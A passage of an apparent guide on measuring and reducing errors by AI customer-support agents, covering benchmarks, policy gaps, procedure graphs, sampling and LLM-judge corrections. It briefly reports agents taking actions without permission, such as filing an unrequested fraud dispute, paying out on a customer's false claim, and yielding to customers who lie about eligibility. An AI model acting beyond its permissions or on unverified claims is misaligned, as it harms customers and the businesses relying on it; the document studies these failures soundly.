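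**Order of steps (about 5%).** The bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while the customer has a pending dispute over a transaction. If a customer asks for both and the agent files the dispute first because the email mentions it first, the bank will reject the credit limit request.

Another of the tasks has a dependency that is easy to miss. A customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank doesn't open business accounts for anyone with a closed account, so the first step blocks the second. Closing the checking account would then leave the customer with only a 12-day-old account, and the bank requires an account to be at least 14 days old before it opens a new savings account. These rules are in separate documents. The agent has to open both new accounts before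 it closes anything, and explain to the customer why.

**Trusting the customer's claim (about 4%).** An agent files a dispute, and the bank's system shows it as under review. The customer then claims that all disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents pay without checking. They show the same tendency to agree with customers, but here they act on the false claim as well as repeating it.

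An agent could mishandle the kettle return in at least three of these ways. It may assume the usual deadline applies, miss the link between the lamp's store credit and the delivery charge, or believe a customer who insists the lamp was full price.

### Scores since March 2026

Newer models do better. In a later update to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 ranked first among 11 model variants, with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Each model could choose between keyword search, search by meaning and direct access to the files. The best pass^4 in March was 13.4%, so GPT-5.5's is about 50% higher. Sierra says pass^4 more than doubled because it compares GPT-5.5 with the set-up that had the best pass^1 in March, whose pass^4 was 9.3%.

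According to Sierra, the strongest agents search again whenever the customer mentions something new, while weaker ones search once and work with what they find. GPT-5.5 made about half as many searches as GPT-5.2, with more precise queries. Many models also carried out the correct actions but then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who only wanted a replacement card.

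At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Artificial Analysis adopted a revised version of the test in August, so these scores are not strictly comparable with March's. It also replaced the test in its main index in September, so the ranking may not include the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

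The best score has roughly doubled in nine months, but the leading model still fails almost half the tasks. Models do much better on the older test sets. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted those sets to Japanese and corrected them, and Claude Fable 5 scored 91% on the airline tasks, 85% on retail and 99% on telecom. Language models can evidently follow a company's rules when there are few enough to fit in the prompt, as there are for many small shops.

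### Failures that belong to the test

Some apparent failures come from the tests. Written rules sometimes allow more than one reasonable answer, and a test that accepts only one will mark the others as wrong.

In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) looked for gaps in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. A policy may fail to cover a situation or an edge case, contain conflicting rules, or depend on a concept that it never defines. It may also permit two actions separately without settling whether a customer may combine them. For example, the airline doesn't allow flight changes on a basic economy ticket, but it does allow an upgrade to a higher cabin, where changes are possible. The policy doesn't settle whether a customer may upgrade in order to change the flight, and different models answered this question differently.

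Gaps like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its attempts at those seven and 64.5% of its attempts at the others. For two weaker models, the difference was only about five points. If the seven tasks were just harder, the strongest model should not have had the largest difference, so Cao concludes that the scores partly reflect whether a model's interpretation matched the answer key. A later version of the benchmark revised all seven tasks but did not change the policy. The agent must now allow the upgrade-and-change route in one task and refuse it in another.

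The kettle shop's rules also leave it unclear which return deadline applies to some holiday orders. Suppose a customer orders on 20 December, receives the parcel on 22 December and asks to return it on 18 January. The first rule allows 30 days, until 21 January. The second gives holiday customers until 15 January. The shop probably meant the holiday rule to extend the deadline, but the wording doesn't make that clear. Two customers in this position may get opposite answers, and neither reply would be a clear error by the model.

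Other tasks are broken. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were unsolvable or had an answer that depended on chance. In some, the agent had to choose between a customer's payment cards but couldn't find out which one the customer wanted. The original airline set was worse, with known problems in 24 of its 50 tasks, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton University benchmark page. These included answer keys that broke the airline's own policy, as a companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, explains.

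Yano and colleagues also found a scoring error that inflated models' scores. The software discarded attempts in which the agent repeatedly returned an empty response, instead of counting them as failures. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks with the error and 28.7% after it was corrected. The scores of strong models changed little.

A more basic limitation is that the banking test checks only the final state of the database. If an agent correctly records $40 to the card and $45 in store credit but tells the customer "We have refunded $85 to your card", it would still pass a test of this kind. An agent can also send an accurate email and fail because it changed a record it should have left alone. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure how many replies contain false statements, and an estimate based on it could be too high or too low.

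A correct final state also does not mean that the agent followed the procedure. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, note that the expected behaviour in τ³-bench's airline tasks typically specifies only the outcome. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, checked whether a telecom support agent based on GPT-5.4 had identified the customer, diagnosed the fault before trying to fix it, obtained consent and confirmed the repair. Only 35% of the attempts that reached the correct outcome passed every check.

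These objections probably explain only part of the low banking scores. None of these audits covers the banking test. If 10% of its tasks were invalid, as in the older sets, the effect would be small. If nearly half were, as in the original airline set, today's 51% would be close to the highest possible score. That seems unlikely, because two reviewers who had not written the task checked each expected result and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. The simulated customer made errors serious enough to prevent success in only 4 of 194 conversations that Shi and colleagues examined. Newer models now pass about twice as many tasks, so the models themselves probably caused most of the failures in March.

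### Taking the procedure out of the prompt

If a model loses track of a long chain of rules, ordinary software can keep track of it instead. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond IVR* with a benchmark, JourneyBench. They represent a support procedure as a graph. Each node is a task, such as verifying the customer's identity, with its own instructions and tools. The connections between nodes have conditions, such as "the risk level is acceptable", which code checks against the results of the tool calls.

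One study compared two agents. The first had the entire procedure in its prompt as a set of if-then statements. The second was given only the instructions for its current step, and after each tool call, code chose the next step and replaced the instructions. The second agent could not skip the risk assessment in a loan application, because it had no access to the approval tool until code moved it to the approval step.

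The test had 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loans and telecom. An agent scored zero for a conversation if it omitted, added or misordered a tool call. Otherwise, its score was the share of values it entered in the calls that were correct. With the graph, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.564 to 0.717. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.649 with the graph, higher than GPT-4o without it.

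Almost all of GPT-4o's gain came from conversations in which something went wrong. When the customer supplied every detail and all the tools worked, its score was 0.87 with either design. The graph raised the score from 0.51 to 0.86 when a tool failed, and from 0.31 to 0.53 when the customer left out a detail. Without the graph, agents often carried on as if the missing step had succeeded. This suggests a graph is most useful in the cases a demonstration tends to leave out.

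The graph did not prevent wrong inputs. Some agents copied an example value from a tool's description instead of using the customer's own, such as a credit score of 700 instead of 720. A wrong input still produces a wrong reply, even when the code applies the rules correctly. The models tested are also old now, and stronger ones may need less support. Balaji and colleagues, who work at the contact-centre company Observe.AI, report that the design handles more than 6,000 calls a day for the company's clients.

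### Guiding the agent from outside

PolicyGuide, the system that Kang and colleagues developed, leaves the agent free to run the conversation and adds a second model to guide it. Before deployment, a language model converts the company's policy into a graph, and the researchers check it against the source. During the conversation, it works as follows:

1. The customer writes.
2. The second model, called the verifier, reads the conversation and identifies every open request.
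3. For each request, it moves through the graph to the first step that the agent hasn't completed. Facts and eligibility count only if a tool has confirmed them, so a customer's claim is not enough.
4. Ordinary code records the position in the graph, so the verifier doesn't have to work it out again from memory.
5. The agent receives an instruction for the next step and then replies.

If the agent tries to change a record too early, the system removes the call and has the verifier explain which step is missing. The system does this only once per customer message, so if the agent repeats the call anyway, the second call goes through.

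Kang and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. Average pass^4 rose from 42% to 62%, but the gain varied greatly.

| Test set | Pass^4 without PolicyGuide | Pass^4 with PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 61% |

The retail difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Telecom gained most because its steps must be done in a fixed order. The researchers counted 54% of the telecom policy's requirements as concerning order, compared with about 4% of the retail policy's. A return like the kettle's is closer to retail because the shop can check most of the conditions in any order. A guide of this kind would probably help less with such a return than with finding a fault on a phone.

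Simply giving the agent the graph did not work. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 25% without the graph, 33% with the graph in the agent's prompt, and 68% with the full system. On 40 retail tasks, adding the graph to the prompt lowered pass^4 from 58% to 35%. With an external verifier that had the original policy text instead of the graph, pass^4 in telecom was only 35%. So the benefit seems to come from combining an explicit procedure with something outside the agent that tracks progress through it.

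The verifier also made the agent harder to deceive. In a test, customers who lied about their eligibility obtained a forbidden change in 20% of attempts without PolicyGuide and 9% with it. The extra model calls cost about $0.40 per conversation, which is acceptable for a disputed bank transfer but perhaps not for a question about opening hours. An audit of 18 failed attempts found that the verifier had handed the customer to a human too early in 10 of them.

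### Eligibility in code

When a rule has definite conditions, a company can have code work out the answer. The kettle shop could write a function that takes the order record, the items and the date of the request, and returns the amounts due to the card, as store credit and for delivery. The model would read the email, pass the right items to the function and put the result into words. Code would take over steps 4 to 7 of the chain, leaving four steps for the model. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of a correct reply rises from 85% to 92%.

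Cao's comparison gives some support for this approach. The retail policy also had gaps, but none affected a task. The retail tools contain 32 checks and block further changes once an order has reached certain states, so an agent can't act on a doubtful interpretation. The airline tools have 18 checks, and the airline policy states that they don't verify eligibility for cancellation or compensation. The comparison covers only two domains, and the airline's rules are also more complicated, so Cao can't separate the effect of the checks from that of simpler rules.

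The effect of adding code depends on whether it calculates the answer or only blocks wrong actions. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, which turns a policy into fixed code that checks each action an agent proposes. It raised pass^1 from 87% to 97% on airline tasks where the agent had to refuse a request, but lowered it from 43% to 21% on tasks where the agent had to make a permitted change. A check like this can stop a $90 refund to the card, but the model still has to work out that the customer should get $40 and $45.

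Code can calculate the wrong deadline or amount if it's given the wrong dates or prices, and the model can still misstate a correct result, so the finished draft needs checking too. Code can't apply rules that require judgement, such as one that allows refunds "in exceptional circumstances". But for deadlines and amounts, writing the code also makes the programmer ask the shop about unclear cases, such as whether a parcel that arrived on 22 December can come back on 18 January. Every customer who asks will then get the same answer.

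## How often errors occur, and how to measure them

A company needs to know what share of its replies to customers contain false information. Benchmark pass rates don't measure this, because they count completed tasks. Few published figures do, and they count different failures in different kinds of replies, so a system with a 5% error rate in one study can be better than a system with a 1% rate in another.

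The measured error rate depends on whether you count replies or conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had people label 400 real chatbot conversations from 2023, each with two replies. Based on the same labels, 31.4% of the replies and 40.8% of the conversations contained hallucinations. These were general chats with older models, so neither figure is an estimate for customer service today.

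An error rate can look lower still when it is measured per statement. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers that three AI tools gave about a set of documents. Twelve answers contained hallucinations, about 31 in all. If every answer made ten statements, about 8% of the statements would be wrong, even though 30% of the answers contained a hallucination.

### Hard cases and everyday traffic

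OlaBench, the ByteDance test set by Gao and colleagues, provides some of the most detailed figures for customer service. Its 1,000 hallucination cases come from past sessions with suspected problems. Each model's hallucination rate on these cases is based on grades from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.5% |
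| OlaMind (ByteDance's own) | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34.0% |

The cases come from conversations that had already caused trouble, so these rates don't represent everyday traffic. For example, if such conversations made up 5% of a company's traffic, and a model erred in 16.5% of them and 1% of the rest, its overall error rate would be about 1.8%.

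The judge adds a second uncertainty. It disagreed with human labels on 17.4% of 5,000 cases, which is more than GPT-5.2's entire hallucination rate. If it was wrong equally often about GPT-5.2's replies, the true rate could be as low as 1%, if nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, or as high as 34%, if they were all missed errors. The two kinds of mistake probably cancel out in part. They also matter less for comparisons, as long as the judge errs in the same way for every model. The large gap between GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking is probably real, but the small one between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro may not be. OlaMind's figure is harder to compare, because ByteDance used the same kind of judgement to train OlaMind.

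After OlaMind's launch, people checked live conversations every day. Gao and colleagues report a hallucination rate under 10%, but don't give the sample size or a more exact figure. In the same checks, they found "critical business risk" in fewer than 0.05% of cases, a category that covers promises the company can't guarantee, admissions of liability, false claims about the bot's role, and insults.

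On the hard cases, OlaMind's business-risk rate was 8.7%, more than 170 times the live rate. For hallucination, the reported figures show only that the live rate was at most about half the test rate. A company therefore can't estimate its everyday error rate by dividing a benchmark rate by a standard factor.

### Replies that match the articles

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports much lower rates. The researchers replayed past support conversations, added some artificial edge cases, and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies. A reply counted as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved help articles didn't support. The rate was 4.8% to 6.2% with simpler retrieval set-ups and less than 0.1% with the full system, which tells the model to prefer retrieved text to its own memory.

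This test measures whether replies are grounded, not whether they are true. The full system also scored 87.8% for completeness, so omissions may now be more common in its replies than fabrications.

*Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) tested an agent that writes step-by-step guidance for support staff rather than replies to customers. On 132 real cases, an LLM judge rated 99.2% of the guidance as equivalent to a human-approved answer. But the agent's quotations from the knowledge base were enough to reconstruct the procedure in only 83.3% of cases. So in at least 21 cases, the guidance matched the approved answer but an employee could not have confirmed it from the quotations alone.

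### The right outcome by the wrong process

In regulated services, a reply can be faulty even if the customer gets what they asked for. Under US rules on electronic payments, a bank may require a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing. If it does, it must tell the customer and give the address where the confirmation should be sent. If an agent files the dispute correctly but omits this notice, the customer won't know they still have to write to the bank.

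*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false-pass" for a run that reaches the right outcome but breaks a rule about how to get there. The benchmark has 120 tasks in six regulated fields. Seven models attempted each task once, with a language model playing the customer. Code checked the final records and whether the model followed rules such as the order of steps, while an LLM judge checked the conversation against a list of requirements.

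Of the 840 runs, 582 (69.3%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (13.8%) also followed the required process. The other 466 were false-passes, which reached the right outcome without following the process. They would have made up 80% of the successes in a test that checked only outcomes.

| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
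| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

The share of conversations that misled the customer may be lower than 86%, because some rules concern internal steps that the customer never sees. In 47 of the false-passes, for example, the agent broke a rule requiring it to read the insurance policy summary before checking whether the person reporting the claim was authorized to report it. That rule comes from an institution's own workflow, not from the law.

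Two kinds of process failure do affect what the customer believes. One is a misleading promise, such as "You will get your money back" before the bank has investigated. A reviewer who knows the bank's limits can mark the false assurance in the text. The other is a missing disclosure. Every sentence in the reply may be true, so the reviewer needs a list of what it has to contain. CXBench has separate rules for promises and disclosures, but Yu and colleagues don't publish separate failure rates.

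The LLM judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false-passes, so the result depends heavily on it. Out of 120 runs, a human expert failed 93 and the judge failed 87, and 83 runs were failed by both. Using GPT-6 Astra as the judge instead raised the overall success rate on 720 runs only from 13.9% to 14.7%. An overly strict judge therefore doesn't seem to explain the low success rate. However, the researchers had used the 120 runs to refine the judge, and software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the rules.

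The choice of scoring rules can affect results more than the choice of judge. The benchmark's software normally submits a request once the customer has confirmed it. In a variant where GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, the model passed both checks in 0.8% of runs. When the researchers rescored the same runs without the rules about submission, it passed both in 18.3%.

### Vendors' rates and the shortage of data on email

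Vendors quote some of the lowest rates. Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* shows the figure "99.9%" above a reference to the agent's "industry-low hallucination rate". This presumably means that 0.1% of something contains a hallucination, but a buyer needs to know whether that is 0.1% of statements, replies or conversations. Intercom also advertises 16.5% fewer hallucinations from Fin's newer model than from the previous one, which could be a fall from about 6% to 5%, or from about 0.12% to 0.10%.

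Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy*, a guide for buyers, warns that vendors claim low hallucination rates without explaining how they measure them. It gives no source for its own hallucination rates, which are under 1% for advanced systems, 2% to 5% for standard retrieval systems and 5% to 15% for models without documents. The guide also puts the factual correctness of leading agents at 95% to 99%. By these figures, an agent could get 5% of its answers at least partly wrong while hallucinating in fewer than 1%, because it can faithfully repeat the wrong article.

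A buyer should treat a vendor's error rate as a claim and ask what counted as an error, who decided, and which customers' messages the sample came from. The buyer should also ask whether the vendor left out messages that its system passed to a person.

Published figures on email are scarce. Wulf and Meierhofer (2025), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services*, worked with 15 technical customer requests. GPT-3.5 removed 345 of the 352 typing errors they had put into reply emails, without changing the content. For answers to customers' questions, they mainly measured how similar in meaning each answer was to past solutions. That doesn't give an error rate, because a wrong answer can be very similar to the right one, as "You have 30 days" is to "You have 14 days".

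The public evidence is too limited to support a general error rate for AI-written support email. Researchers have counted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, but those messages differ from the ones a shop sends its customers, and figures from regulators are hard to find.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Replies examined | Who judged | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, test set | A hallucination | 1,000 cases from past sessions with suspected problems | LLM judge | 16.5% for GPT-5.2, 20.1% for Gemini 3 Pro |
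| Gao and colleagues, live use | A hallucination | Live conversations with ByteDance's own model | People | Under 10% |
| *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* | Any claim that the retrieved articles don't support | Replayed conversations and artificial cases | LLM judge | 4.8–6.2% with simpler set-ups, under 0.1% with the full system |
| *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* | Guidance that differs from the approved answer | 132 real cases, with guidance for staff | LLM judge | 0.8% |
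| Yu and colleagues | A wrong outcome or a broken process rule | 840 simulated conversations | Code and an LLM judge | 86.2% |
| Fin | An unsupported or fabricated claim | Not stated | Not stated | Under 1% for "advanced" systems |

### Drawing a sample

A company can learn more from a random sample of its own replies than from any of these figures. Complaints are a poor substitute, because customers who believe a false reply have no reason to complain. In an agent-assist system, the model's original drafts show how well the model works, while the emails that employees sent show what customers were told. The sample is best limited to one reply per conversation, because a wrong date in one email often reappears in the next.

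A simple random sample may contain very few replies of a rare but difficult type, such as holiday returns. Reviewers can take extra replies of that type and then weight each type by its share of the traffic. Suppose 80% of the kettle shop's emails ask where an order is and 20% ask about returns. Reviewers check 200 replies of each type and find errors in 2 replies about deliveries and 20 about returns. In total, 22 of the 400 replies contain errors, or 5.5%. Weighting by traffic gives an estimated rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% for all of the shop's replies.

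A shop should record or publish the error rate among answered messages together with the share of messages that the system answered. If the system answers half of all messages and gets 2% of those wrong, 1% of all messages receive a false reply. A system with the same 2% error rate that answers every message would mislead twice as many customers.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

Suppose the model sends this reply to the customer who ordered the kettle and the lamp: "Your order falls within our holiday return period, so you can return both items until 15 January. We will refund $85 to your card. I have emailed you a return label." A reviewer splits the reply into claims and checks each one.

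| Claim | What the reviewer consults | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The order falls within the holiday period | The order date and the holiday rule | True |
| The customer can return both items until 15 January | The holiday rule | True |
| The shop will refund $85 to the card | The prices and the rule on sale items | False, because $45 of it is store credit |
| The system has emailed a return label | The log of tool calls | False, because the log shows no label |

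The reviewer also records an omission, because the customer asked for all the money back and the reply doesn't mention that the shop keeps the $5 delivery charge. Half of the reply's claims are false, but it still counts as one faulty reply. Both counts are useful, since counting replies shows how many customers received an error and counting claims shows what kind of error to fix.

Reviewers should check claims against the policy itself, not just the articles the model retrieved. They need the policy and the order record as they stood when the reply went out, because either may have changed since. If neither one confirms or contradicts a claim, reviewers should label it "unsupported".

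Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a company gives a minor error 1 point and a serious one 20. In 1,000 replies, one system makes 48 minor errors and 2 serious ones, for 88 points. Another makes 10 of each, for 210 points. The second system makes fewer than half as many errors but does more harm. The weights are a business decision, so the company should also record the unweighted counts. For errors like those in the kettle case, it could count the money lost instead of points.

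Asking a failed question again in different words can help find the cause of the error. Kim and colleagues did this with factual questions. If at least one version got the right answer, the model had access to the fact but used it inconsistently, and a better prompt might help. If none did, the model probably needed new information. About ten versions of a question were enough for a fairly stable result. Kim and colleagues tested general knowledge, but a company could do the same with a customer's question and the articles supplied with it.

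### When reviewers disagree

Two people should label the replies independently, because even trained reviewers disagree about what counts as an error. Ren and colleagues had three trained annotators label the same 200 conversations. Their agreement on whether a reply contained a hallucination, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.591. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

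κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.591 counts as moderate. If each annotator flagged about 31% of replies, the share in the full data set, they would agree about 57% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.591 would then mean they actually agreed about 82% of the time.

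When errors are rare, simple agreement is even more misleading. Suppose two reviewers each flag 50 of 1,000 replies, but only 30 of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on 96% of the replies, yet kappa is only about 0.58. The error rate is 3% if both reviewers have to flag a reply and 7% if one is enough, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

Discussing the disagreements will show why reviewers disagree. Sometimes one reviewer has missed a rule. At other times the rule is unclear, as with the parcel that arrived on 22 December, and the company has to decide what it means. In Ren and colleagues' study, a lead annotator settled the disagreements, and one annotator then labelled another 200 conversations alone. Most companies could divide the work in a similar way.

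Where employees already check AI drafts, their edits can also be used to test the labels. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a live support system in which support staff annotate the model's answers as they work. Reviewers look for conflicts between those annotations and the replies the staff actually sent. If an employee marks a draft as correct but changes the date before sending it, either the annotation or the edit must be wrong.

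### How many replies to check

Finding no errors in a sample does not prove that there are none. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n random replies are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 300 replies, this chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%. So a company that finds no errors in 300 random replies can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of replies checked.

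Fin's guide advises buyers to audit at least 200 responses. Even if all 200 are correct, the true error rate could still be 1.5%, so an audit of that size can't confirm the guide's own figure of under 1%. A company needs about 3,000 replies with no errors to support a claim of under 0.1%. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* reports one failure in 132 cases, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3.5%.

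Measuring a rate precisely takes more replies than showing that it is low. The usual formula for 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error. For a rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 replies. A margin of two points requires only about 460. These numbers apply to each group the company measures separately, so measuring five types of request to within one point would take more than 9,000 replies.

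Showing that a new version makes fewer errors takes even more replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, a company needs about 6,700 replies from each version. It needs fewer if both versions answer the same messages, because differences between the messages then matter less. For most companies, it is more practical to look for large differences in the riskiest types of request.

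### What an LLM judge can miss

Most companies can't have people read thousands of replies after every change, so they use an LLM judge for most of them. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which describes an agent that sorts customers' cases, found that automatic grading agreed with people 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only around 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy.

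Agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge when errors are rare. If 5% of replies are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time. The useful measures are sensitivity, the share of faulty replies the judge flags, and specificity, the share of correct replies it passes. A judge that approves everything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested their company's food and drink ordering agent with simulated customers of a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

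The language model inside the check had detected many such problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice, and personalisation, and 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents ended up under tone of voice. The pass-or-fail decision did not use these scores, so none of the notes caused a failure. A company could discover a fault like this by running replies with known errors through the whole system and checking whether they trigger an alarm.

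The judge often caught errors that were visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It was much worse at catching errors that depended on earlier messages, such as an item the customer had never added to the cart. It also tended to miss wrong prices because it didn't compare them with the cart data. Similarly, a judge that sees only the reply to the kettle customer has no record that the lamp was on sale.

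Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published hallucination methods and found that automatic detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. A company that relied on such a detector might count "I'm not sure, so I'll ask a colleague" as a hallucination but fail to flag a made-up deadline.

### Correcting the judge's count

If a company knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true error rate from the share of replies that the judge flags. Suppose the judge has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 50 of 1,000 replies contain an error. The judge flags 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct replies. In total it flags 135 replies, or 13.5%, although the true error rate is 5%.

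*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this relationship as a formula, where θ is the true rate, p the flagged share, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term covers the errors that the judge catches and the second covers its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

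With the numbers above, θ = (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%.

The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. CXBench, for example, compared the judge with the human expert. If a process failure counts as the error, the judge flagged 83 of the 93 runs that the expert failed, a sensitivity of 89%. It passed 23 of the 27 runs that the expert passed, a specificity of 85%. With only 27 runs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

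That uncertainty matters most when errors are rare, because most flags are then false alarms. In the example with a flagged share of 13.5%, a specificity of 88% instead of 90% would lower the estimated error rate from 5% to 2.2%, and a specificity of 92% would raise it to 7.6%. To know the specificity to within two points, people would have to label about 860 correct replies. That is nearly half the work of measuring the error rate to within one point by hand, so the judge saves labour mainly when the company uses it many times.

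The correction is also less reliable with a weaker judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small. If the denominator is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the result. If it is zero, the formula gives no answer. The ordering agent's quality check has this problem because it passed everything regardless of quality. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate from such a check.

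An alternative method called PPI++ starts from the error rate that people found and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the labelled replies)

Suppose people find errors in 6% of 400 replies. The judge flags 15.5% of those 400 but only 13.5% of a much larger sample, so the 400 probably contain slightly more errors than average. With λ at 0.3, the estimate falls to 6% − 0.3 × 2% = 5.4%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's flags are unrelated to real errors, the best λ is zero and the estimate stays at the 6% people found, so a bad judge does little harm.

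PPI++ needs new human labels for each system tested. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a company can in principle label one set of replies and reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity for later models. But this works only if the judge is equally good at detecting the new model's errors. If a new model stops inventing policies but still misapplies real ones, the judge may flag a smaller share of its replies partly because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

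## Giving the model the right facts

A model can only apply the rules it receives. The kettle shop has four rules on returns and could put them all in every prompt. Airbnb has 2,881 internal support articles, according to *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, so its system has to pick a few for each case. If it picks the wrong ones, a stronger model won't help much. Good retrieval is not enough on its own, since agents in the τ-Knowledge banking test failed most tasks even with every necessary document in the prompt.

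### Splitting articles into passages

A search usually returns passages, not whole articles, so someone has to decide where to split each article. The simplest method is to split at a fixed length. Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Grahak-Nyay*, tried this for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints. It split long answers across several passages, so a search could miss crucial parts, and it put short answers in the same passage as unrelated ones, which added noise. The researchers switched to putting one question and its answer in each passage.

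Splitting an answer across passages is especially risky with a returns policy. If an article gives the 30-day limit in its second paragraph and the exception for holiday orders in its ninth, a cut between them leaves a passage that has the rule without the exception but still reads as complete. Cutting at headings and keeping each rule with its exceptions is safer.

### Similarity and keywords

The system next turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The system does the same with the customer's question and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

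cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the two arrows' lengths, so that after dividing, only their directions count. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, measuring how much a text is about returns, refunds and the holiday season. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning. The kettle customer's request to return everything for a full refund might become (3, 2, 0), the ordinary returns article (4, 1, 0), and the holiday returns article (2, 0, 3). The holiday article scores poorly because the customer didn't mention the holiday season. If the system adds "ordered on 20 November, during the holiday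 period" to the search, the query might become (3, 2, 2).

| Article | Similarity to the customer's words | Similarity with the order date added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Holiday returns | 0.46 | 0.81 |

If the search uses only the customer's words, a system that discards every result scoring below 0.7 gives the model only the ordinary returns article. That article gives customers 30 days from delivery, and the order arrived 36 days ago, so the model flatly refuses the return. The refusal follows correctly from the information in the prompt, and nothing there indicates that a rule is missing, so the reply isn't hedged.

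The clue to the holiday rule was in the order record, not in the email. A system can therefore find more of the relevant rules by looking up the order before searching the articles.

Keyword search usually uses BM25, which scores a passage by how often it contains the words of the query. Rare words count for more, and long passages get no advantage just for their length. BM25 is good at finding product codes and error numbers, which embeddings can fail to tell apart, but it may miss an article about "returns" when the customer writes "send back". Many systems, like the one Wu and colleagues describe, therefore combine the two methods in a hybrid search.

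The choice of search method may make little difference. Airbnb's researchers tried three methods on their 132 cases. The agent's quotations were enough to reconstruct the approved procedure in 110 cases with hybrid search, 104 with embeddings alone and 103 with keywords alone. These differences could easily be due to chance.

### Home Depot's tests

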